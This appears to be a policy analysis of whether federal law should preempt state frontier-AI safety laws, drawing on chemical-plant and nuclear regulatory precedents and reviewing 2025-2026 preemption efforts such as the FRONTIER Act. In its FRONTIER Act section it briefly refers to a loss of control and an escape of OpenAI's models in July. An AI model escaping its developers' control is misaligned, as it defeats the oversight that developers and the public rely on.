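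Under the programme, companies also submitted the names of employees and unescorted visitors, and CISA checked them against the government's terrorist watchlist. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list.

Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate two days before the deadline. CISA estimated four months after the expiry that at least 200 more facilities had since acquired dangerous chemicals that needed better protection.

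Congress had not revived the programme by the September 2026 audit. CISA offered voluntary help instead, but had cut much of it. Its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. GAO recommended a voluntary way for companies to check employees for terrorist ties, but the department rejected this in August, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. GAO also found that CISA no longer kept its old inspection data in a form auditors could readily review.

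New Jersey's security rules rest on state law, so they did not expire with the federal programme. Other states seem to have done little to replace it. According to GAO, owners of high-risk plants now decide for themselves what protection they need. GAO mentions no state that took over the federal inspections, but it was auditing CISA rather than the states, so it may have missed a state programme.

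A state that wanted to fill the gap could have hired its own inspectors to do most of what the federal inspectors did, such as looking at fences and alarms. It would have had much more trouble replacing the watchlist checks, which use databases that plant owners cannot search. DHS considers identifying people with terrorist ties to be inherently a job for government. Federal agencies share the watchlist only with government bodies that have an arrangement for receiving it, so a state would have needed federal cooperation to run the checks.

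If the 2006 draft had become permanent law, it would also have stopped displacing state rules when the federal authority expired. New Jersey could then have enforced its old rules again, assuming it had kept them. But after 16 years without enforcing them, it might no longer have had the inspectors, records or working relationships with companies it needed to restart immediately.

### Nuclear safety and the states' other interests

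Congress gave the states a much smaller role in nuclear power. In 1946 it made nuclear materials a federal monopoly, and in 1954 it let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licences and sets radiation safety standards. States kept their ordinary powers over electricity, such as setting prices and deciding whether a region needs another power station.

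The Supreme Court had to distinguish safety regulation from economic regulation in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California had barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working technology for permanently disposing of their high-level waste. The utilities argued that this was a safety rule. California said its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for an idle reactor.

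The Court agreed with the utilities that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers that Congress had given to the states. A state therefore could not ban reactors on safety grounds. But the Court accepted that California had passed its law for economic reasons, and upheld it. It declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because a state could still stop a new reactor by refusing, on economic grounds, to certify that it was needed.

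The utilities also argued that California was obstructing the national goal of developing nuclear power. The Court replied that Congress had not meant to promote nuclear power "at all costs" and had left the economic decisions to the states. A developer who argues that a state AI law obstructs American leadership would face a similar reply unless Congress had written that goal into a statute and shown that it outweighed state powers.

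In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company wanted to mine the largest known uranium deposit in the country, but Virginia had banned uranium mining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't regulate mining on private land, but it does regulate the later stages, in which a mill extracts uranium from the ore and leaves radioactive waste. The company argued that Virginia's real reason for banning mining, the one stage it could regulate, was fear of radiation from the later stages.

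Six justices ruled for Virginia. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two others, declined to examine the legislators' private motives because the federal statute did not cover private mining. Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two others, dissented because he thought a state should not be able to use its power over mining to control nuclear safety indirectly.

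Neither case would protect a state AI law if Congress took control of frontier AI safety as it did of reactor safety. SB 53 is openly about catastrophic risk, so California could hardly defend its incident reports as an economic measure. The cases matter because they show that Congress had to do a great deal to exclude the states from nuclear safety, and that the states still kept considerable power. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar a $10 million punitive award under Oklahoma law over a plutonium worker's contamination.

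### The Agreement States

In 1959, Congress added section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act to let states regulate the safety of some nuclear materials. Under that section, a governor can sign an agreement in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives up its health and safety authority over certain materials in the state, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). These include the radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer and builders use to check welds. The agreements can't cover reactors or enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC keeps its authority over the "common defense and security", even for materials that a state regulates.

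Kentucky signed the first agreement in 1962. Indiana became the 41st Agreement State when its governor signed on 24 September 2026, according to WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026). NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) shows that before Indiana joined, Agreement States already accounted for 14,916 of the country's 16,740 specific licences, or 89 per cent. California alone had 1,563. The NRC still licenses federal agencies inside Agreement States, including military hospitals in Texas, where the state licenses private hospitals.

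Before giving a state this authority, the NRC checks that the state's programme can protect the public and is compatible with the national one, and it repeats the review periodically. It tells states which federal rules they must copy and where they may differ, and usually gives them three years to adopt a new rule.

That can prevent a state from being more cautious than the federal government. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WBAA that the NRC was proposing to drop the principle that companies should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already below the legal limit. He said Indiana would not be able to set stricter protections for workers. For chemical plants, by contrast, Congress expressly let states go further.

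At the NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States and Council of Radiation Control* (2026) in June, Sarah Sanderlin, the chair of the states' organisation, listed shortages of staff, training and specialists among the states. Some states borrow inspectors from their neighbours, and some of those inspectors do the extra work in their spare time. But Sanderlin said that the states were the experts on fusion machines, and her predecessor, Beth Shelton, said they had decades of experience regulating research versions. Massachusetts and Washington had already licensed commercial fusion companies, and Tennessee's own fusion rules took effect on the day of the meeting, when the NRC had only proposed its rules.

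### How the Commission changed the basis of its security orders

After September 2001, the NRC worried that terrorists might steal a radioactive source and pack it around explosives to make a "dirty bomb", so it ordered companies that held large sources to guard them better. It could issue those orders under either of two legal powers, and its choice determined who would enforce them.

According to the NRC's *Security Orders and Requirements*, when the NRC acts to protect public health and safety, Agreement States issue matching requirements to their own licensees, inspect them and punish violations. When the NRC acts for the common defence and security, it keeps control, even if the company holds a state licence. A state can inspect on the NRC's behalf under a separate agreement, but it has no enforcement power of its own. The company must obey either kind of order.

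The NRC issued its first orders under its defence power, and they covered manufacturers, distributors and certain large irradiators. By 2005 its staff had planned further controls for four more groups of licensees, and the states asked for a larger role in overseeing them. In July the commissioners had to decide whether to issue these controls under the defence power or under the power to protect health and safety. NRC's *Staff Response to SRM for COMSECY-05-0015* (2005) contains their votes and reasons.

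Chairman Nils Diaz voted for health and safety because it would save time and travel. A state inspector checking a hospital's radiation safety could check the locks on the same visit. Commissioner Peter Lyons agreed, and noted that the Commission would not give up any of its defence authority.

Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield had strongly supported using the defence power for large sources and always expected that the states could take over below some size. He accepted the threshold that the staff and the states proposed. He wrote that "we are changing the basis for these requirements" but that the need for them was as urgent as before. He also wanted a plan for taking back authority from any state that fell behind.

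Commissioner Gregory Jaczko voted no. He pointed out that the orders were a response to terrorism, so the Commission plainly had the power to issue them itself. Some states had tight budgets and been slow to adopt ordinary rules. He warned that if a few failed, the country would have a "patchwork set of security measures". He accepted that most states regulated well, but questioned whether all of them could do the work on time.

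The majority prevailed by three votes to one. Under the controls, a licensee could let people near a large source unescorted only after finding them trustworthy and reliable. It had to detect an intruder immediately and arrange in advance how the local police would respond. A portable device needed two independent physical barriers against theft whenever nobody was watching it. Information about these protections was sensitive, and the licensee could share it only with trustworthy people who needed to know.

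The NRC required Agreement States to impose the new controls through binding requirements, issued in parallel with the federal order. The NRC issued its order on 1 December 2005, and the Agreement States had issued their requirements by the next day, according to an NRC press release. About 2,200 licensees nationwide received the requirements. This quick issuance answers Jaczko's fear of delay at that stage, but it does not show that every hospital had installed its locks. Merrifield expected the first round of inspections to take as long as three years.

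In the same year, the NRC used its defence power to require extra security measures when licensees transported large quantities of radioactive material. The order, published in August, rested on an authority that "has not been relinquished to the Agreement States" (NRC, 2005). Another defence-based order required compliance even where a state's regulations or licences said otherwise. A state could therefore enforce the security rules for a radioactive source in a hospital treatment room, but federal officials took over when the source was moved by lorry if it was more than 100 times the threshold.

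The division shifted again in 2013, when the Commission replaced the orders with a permanent rule. NRC's *10 CFR Part 37* says Agreement States adopted compatible versions by the March 2016 deadline. The Commission then withdrew the security orders it had issued under its defence power, with one exception. According to NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), the Commission and the states now share responsibility for the safety and security of about 80,000 of these risk-significant quantities of radioactive material.

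### Who decides where the line falls

| What needs protecting | Federal role | State role |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, 2007 to 2023 | DHS set standards and inspected high-risk plants | Could set stricter rules unless they actually conflicted |
| Chemical plants since July 2023 | CISA gives voluntary advice | May regulate, as New Jersey does |
| Nuclear reactors | The NRC licenses them and controls radiation safety | Decide on electricity needs, prices and other non-safety matters |
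| Radioactive sources in hospitals and industry | The NRC sets compatible national rules and reviews state programmes | Agreement States license, inspect and enforce |
| Large radioactive shipments under the 2005 order | The NRC enforced its order under the defence power | Could inspect for the NRC by separate agreement |

The nature of a hazard influences these choices. Nuclear bombs depended on secrets that Congress wanted few people to know, while thousands of ordinary businesses already used chlorine. Reactors are few, expensive and technically demanding, which makes a single regulator more attractive. One could reasonably argue that frontier AI resembles a reactor more than a paper mill.

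But the states' role depended on more than the hazard. In July 2005 the Commission voted to change the legal basis for guarding radioactive sources, which gave the states a job they would not otherwise have had. A stolen caesium source was still just as dangerous, and terrorism was still the reason for guarding it. The Commission could make the change because Congress had created two separate powers in the Atomic Energy Act. With chemical plants, the department first claimed more control than Congress wanted it to have, and Congress corrected it within a year.

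Congress has made no comparable choice for AI. A company that says frontier models are too dangerous for states to regulate is describing one arrangement Congress could adopt, but the danger alone does not make it law.

### An AI version of each arrangement

Under the chemical model, Congress could tell the Commerce Department to set minimum security standards for frontier AI developers and inspect the developers, while protecting stricter state rules. A federal rule might limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. New York could also require two people to approve any direct access. The developer could meet both requirements, so there would be no actual conflict.

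Congress could also create a protected category for developers' vulnerability assessments. The Commerce Department could then share an assessment with trained staff at California's Office of Emergency Services, who could not release it in response to public-records requests. The statute could give states a right to certain summaries, which would avoid the weakness of the chemical programme, where a Cabinet secretary controlled all access. Developers would still dislike answering to several regulators, but state rules would provide some protection if Congress let the federal AI programme expire, as it did with the chemical programme in 2023.

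Under the reactor model, Congress would put a federal agency in sole charge of frontier safety, perhaps with the power to license each model before release. This would probably preempt at least the safety provisions of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. California could still refuse to connect a data centre because it would overload the electric grid, but not because its models might help someone make a pathogen. Injured people might keep their right to sue under state law, as the plaintiff in *Silkwood* did, unless Congress removed it.

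Congress's exclusion of the states from reactor safety is the closest match to what OpenAI asked for in 2024. But Congress gave the job to a federal regulator that could refuse a licence, send inspectors and shut down a plant. CAISI can do none of these things, so a law that displaced the states without creating such a regulator would follow only part of the reactor precedent.

Under the Agreement State model, the Commerce Department could write national rules and let qualified states enforce them. In California, the governor would sign an agreement, and federal reviewers would check that Cal OES had enough engineers and could keep secrets. State inspectors would examine how a developer vets its staff, guards its model weights and follows its testing plan. Commerce would keep the tasks that depend on intelligence, such as judging whether a defence could stop a particular foreign spy agency.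 It could also take back a state's authority if the state's office did not do the job properly.

The 2005 episode suggests how this might work for AI. The Commerce Department could issue a rule on guarding model weights under a health and safety power, so that California could enforce it, and a separate rule for military models under a defence power. The two rules might require nearly the same security measures. Congress would first have to give the department both powers, because export law does not give it general authority over how developers store their weights.

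The model suits frontier AI less well in other respects. States save the NRC a lot of travel because thousands of hospitals, factories and universities hold radioactive sources. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, many of them in California, so most states would have none to inspect. States can reasonably take three years to copy a new rule about caesium, but a rule about a frontier model could be obsolete before the first state adopted it. And if federal officials decided that every rule had to be uniform, a state could have to enforce a standard it thought too weak, which is Lyman's complaint about Indiana.

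## Attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Congress could adopt any of these arrangements for AI, but it adopted none between the summer of 2025 and December 2026. In that time the White House, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and several members of Congress tried to displace state AI laws or stop new ones from passing. Many of those laws had little to do with national security.

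### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, Congress considered the broadest attempt, a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Laws that made AI easier to develop or use would have been exempt. A compromise shortened the moratorium to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

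The moratorium would have blocked state laws on software that screens job applicants as well as on models that might help someone build a weapon. National security is an argument for overriding state laws only on the weapons-related models. Even for those models, the moratorium would have done little for security, because it would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it. A state rule on weapons risks would have lapsed with no federal rule to replace it.

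President Trump tried next, with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. A state could keep such a law and lose the money, so the condition pressured legislators without overriding any law they had passed. "Onerous" also describes a law's burden rather than its subject, so a law on automated hiring could qualify as easily as one on pathogens.

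Trump also ordered the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He would not have needed that law if he could have overridden the states himself.

### Colorado and Utah

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have helped bring about the change, but they produced no ruling that federal law overrode the original act. Even a federal victory might have had little bearing on SB 53, because the Colorado act dealt mainly with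 algorithmic bias.

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to the frontier laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill that used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan.

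On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and considered it "unfixable". The published sentence gives no security reason and opposes the whole bill, including its child protection plan. The letter had no legal force. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia says he withdrew it. In June he won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the White House's opposition evidently did not ruin his standing with Republican voters.

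### The March framework and the Federal Trade Commission

On 20 March the White House published a framework for legislation and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was only a proposal, so it left every state law in force.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that act almost seven weeks earlier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

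The quoted theory is ordinary conflict preemption, which requires an actual conflict between state and federal law. An agency can use a policy statement to announce how it reads a statute, but not to create a conflict that the statute does not contain. To apply the theory to SB 53, the FTC would have to identify a federal consumer-protection rule that a developer breaks by publishing an accurate summary of its safety tests.

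### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. This attempt did have a direct link to national security. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support the draft. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced state safety rules with federal ones.

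Much of the draft follows SB 53. It would have required developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Licensed private auditors would have examined the largest developers every six months. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times the budget that the Associated Press reported for the office.

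In return, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. "Development" included choosing training goals, training the model, changing its weights and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. States could still have enforced general laws and laws about what happens after a model's release.

The reach of that clause was uncertain because no earlier federal statute used the words "specifically regulating". Bullock read the phrase as narrower than "relating to", which is very broad, but broader than "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the forbidden subject. He expected courts to look at a state law's effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Court held that the ban in effect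 regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. By the same reasoning, a state that banned the sale of models trained without safety tests would be regulating training.

On that reading, the clause would have overridden more than frontier safety laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly have reached a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, a subject unrelated to national defense. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance, mainly because of the laws it would have kept states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

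The draft would probably override Illinois's new law. That law requires audits of how developers assess and limit risks before release, and the draft counted such assessments as development. The Future of Privacy Forum also expected the clause to have its greatest effect on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

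Other critics disliked the exchange itself. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the federal half was too weak.

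### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The sponsors spent seven weeks on revisions and introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Lori Trahan's office.

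Section 9(b) of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning outside audits, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The ban has no end date, so Fiefia's complaint in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" applies better to the June draft than to this bill. The savings clauses would preserve general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

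The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" makes this less certain than the sponsors intended, because California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. A court might still take the summary as evidence of what Congress meant. Even if the sponsors' reading prevailed, parts of the state laws would survive.

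| State rule | Likely result under section 9(b) |
|---|---|
| Published frameworks and transparency reports | Displaced |
| Confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries | Displaced |
| Illinois's annual audit | Displaced |
| Protection of employees who report dangers | Probably survives, because it governs retaliation |
| New York's disclosure of large owners | Unclear |
| A duty to protect weights, like SB 1047's | Arguably survives |
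| Safety conditions in the state's own purchasing contracts | Survive |

The bill leaves unclear how far states could regulate the security of model weights, which is odd for a bill about catastrophic risk. A state could no longer require a developer to describe how it protects its weights. But on a plain reading, a state law that required reasonable protections, with no report or audit, would fall outside all three preempted areas. A developer challenging such a law would have to argue that it obstructed the federal act as a whole.

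Section 9(b) would also protect companies that have few or no duties under the bill. The bill would require a developer to publish a framework only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, but the ban on state duties would cover the developer of any AI model. For example, a small company might use a tenth of the threshold computing power to train a specialised biology model that could help someone alter a virus. The bill would not require that company to publish a framework, and California could not require one either. Governor Newsom had worried about such models when he vetoed SB 1047.

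The bill would also create a gap in time, because developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks, while section 9 has no delayed start. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, as quoted by Capitol Releases.

The bill would fix several security weaknesses in the state laws. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which would cover a theft by a foreign intelligence service and the escape of OpenAI's models in July. If a state attorney general thought one of the very largest developers had redacted too much from an auditor's assessment, the attorney general could ask a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the full text and decide within 30 days.

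The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, unlike Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No federal official could use any other means to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce might still use export law on other grounds, such as diversion to a foreign army.

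Despite this attention to security, the sponsors based the bill on Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce and kept a role for the states. State attorneys general could choose to receive the auditors' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would have to notify the U.S. Attorney General and give way if he sued over the same violation. It is hard to believe that catastrophic AI risk is unsuitable for state officials to handle when a bill written to address it would let them enforce its rules.

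A state attorney general or a nonprofit might use general state law to ask a court to restrict a model's development, for example by arguing that the work is a public nuisance. Section 9(b) would probably not prevent such a suit, because the savings clause protects general laws and an order to stop training is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. The rule that only Commerce may halt a model applies only to federal officials, so it does not bind state judges.

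If the bill became law, a developer would have a serious argument that Congress wanted one official to weigh these risks and that a state court's order would obstruct that plan. Until then, a developer that invoked national security would still have to identify an existing statute, a valid federal order or a constitutional limit that the suit conflicted with.

The bill limits one kind of state lawsuit outside section 9. A licensed auditor would be immune from state and federal claims over a catastrophe that an assessed model caused, except for willful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury. For example, a hospital that lost $20 million because an auditor carelessly overlooked a flaw could not recover the money from the auditor.

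### Trahan's move to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that calls for floor preemption, under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. She has not released the full text.

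A federal floor would preserve most of the stricter state duties, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal act required developers to report any stolen weights within 15 days, as the June draft did. New York has a stricter deadline of 72 hours but requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, New York could keep its deadline for thefts that hurt someone, and the federal rule would cover the rest. If the court compared the laws as wholes, it would be unclear which one is stricter.

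National security makes it harder to compare how protective state and federal rules are, because more disclosure does not always mean more protection. A state might require developers to publish complete results from biological tests, which would help the public judge a model but might also help a terrorist. Congress could address this by copying the chemical-plant statute, which let states set stricter rules unless there was an "actual conflict" with federal law, and by specifying that a state rule creates such a conflict if it requires a disclosure that Commerce has validly forbidden.

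Butler, who leads EPIC, argued for something similar at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflict preemption to resolve direct conflicts between federal and state law, Keith reports. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wanted one standard for all 50 states, though he said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." A federal floor would not give him that standard, because any state could still set stricter rules.

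### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities make another broad moratorium unlikely before 2029, but they don't make a federal floor likely. Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, was still in committee and will expire with the current Congress in early January, so she must introduce it again. It would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump, who has spent a year trying to remove state rules, could veto a bill that protects them. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

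Nobody on the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year, so the states have no reason to wait. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. But resistance to preemption does not closely follow party lines, as Fiefia's career in Utah suggests.

### Do state rules cost the country its lead over China?

OpenAI (2025) argued to Governor Newsom on 12 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards "bog down their US competitors". It asked readers to imagine how the Space Race would have gone if a tangle of state rules had delayed work on transistors.

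The strongest argument for overriding state laws is that small delays matter if the American lead is short. An engineer who spends a month adapting safety documents for different states loses a month of work on improving a model or its defences. A Chinese developer with no American customers doesn't have to do this. A company also cannot plan around the three frontier laws alone, because legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and others may follow. On this view, one good federal law could protect the public at least as well with less effort.

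Each step in the argument is plausible, and together they make a fair case for Congress to act. The case for removing the state laws before Congress has written a replacement depends on how much those laws slow anyone down.

**Costs for the firms covered.** If a developer just above the states' $500 million revenue threshold employed ten people at $400,000 each solely to write frameworks and reports for the states, they would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of its revenue. For a much larger developer, the share would be much smaller. Bullock describes SB 53 as "light-touch" and says it imposes very few obligations. OpenAI acknowledged in its letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It asked California to exempt small developers, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties.

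No frontier law makes a developer wait for a state's permission, a delay that could matter more than money. A developer can use one framework for California, New York and Illinois. Incident reporting rules vary more, but a company will probably not have to file many reports. The conflicts Schruers described in December involved other subjects, such as laws that require websites to verify ages but also restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Those laws may be bad, but they are not evidence about SB 53.

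The clearest case of a government keeping an American frontier model from its customers in 2026 was a federal export order from the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Commerce may have had a good reason, but no one has reported a comparable interruption from a year of SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would impose stricter requirements on developers than the state laws it would displace. Like Illinois's act, it requires annual audits, and it adds continuing assessment of the largest firms and fines that grow each day. Yet a statement from Jay Obernolte's office describes it as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". A co-sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said it would cover only a "handful of companies". If those companies can meet these requirements and stay ahead of China, the lighter state requirements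 are unlikely to be holding them back.

The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA. In November 2025 he estimated that preempting these laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that he attributed to faster AI adoption. The total depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

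The $600 billion estimate of lost federal revenue depends on how much state laws discourage ordinary businesses from using AI. A bank might put off buying a lending tool because it fears Colorado's rules on bias, but a developer's incident report to Cal OES would give it no such reason to wait. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and the frontier laws are a tiny part of that activity. Federal revenue also does not measure the US lead over China. Even if the estimate were right, it would not show how much of the loss came from frontier safety rules, or whether those rules had helped any Chinese developer catch up.

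A direct test of whether state laws affect the gap between American and Chinese AI would compare each country's best models before and after the laws' duties began, and separate the effect of those duties from the effects of chips, money, talent and distillation. It is too early to do this, because SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the other two acts have not taken effect. A change in the American lead in 2026, in either direction, would not by itself show whether SB 53 had harmed it.

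Federal policy on chips could affect the race far more directly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

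If each of Tencent's chips sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 150,000 of them would take about 19 days to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals may not have helped any Chinese developer yet. Members of both parties want to restrict such sales in the year-end defence bill.

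One argument for the sales is that Chinese companies that buy American chips may be slower to build their own. But an administration that thought the United States could sell China 880,000 chips and keep its lead would have trouble explaining why a published safety framework endangers that lead. Approving the sales could also weaken the government's case in court if it argued that SB 53 obstructs a federal policy of keeping China behind.

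### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI has partly moved away from its 2024 position that the federal government should write and enforce the rules for frontier models. In the August 2025 letter it still wanted national standards, but it did not ask California to withdraw. Instead, it asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if the company had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI would not have offered the European code as a substitute if it thought that any safety rules set outside the federal government endangered national security. Its complaint in 2025 was mainly about duplication, which SB 53 partly addresses by allowing a federal standard to replace the state's incident reports.

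In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's bill, which requires yearly outside audits. After the June export order, Anthropic also called for a clearer federal process for restricting models. It evidently considered this compatible with accepting audits under the Illinois law.
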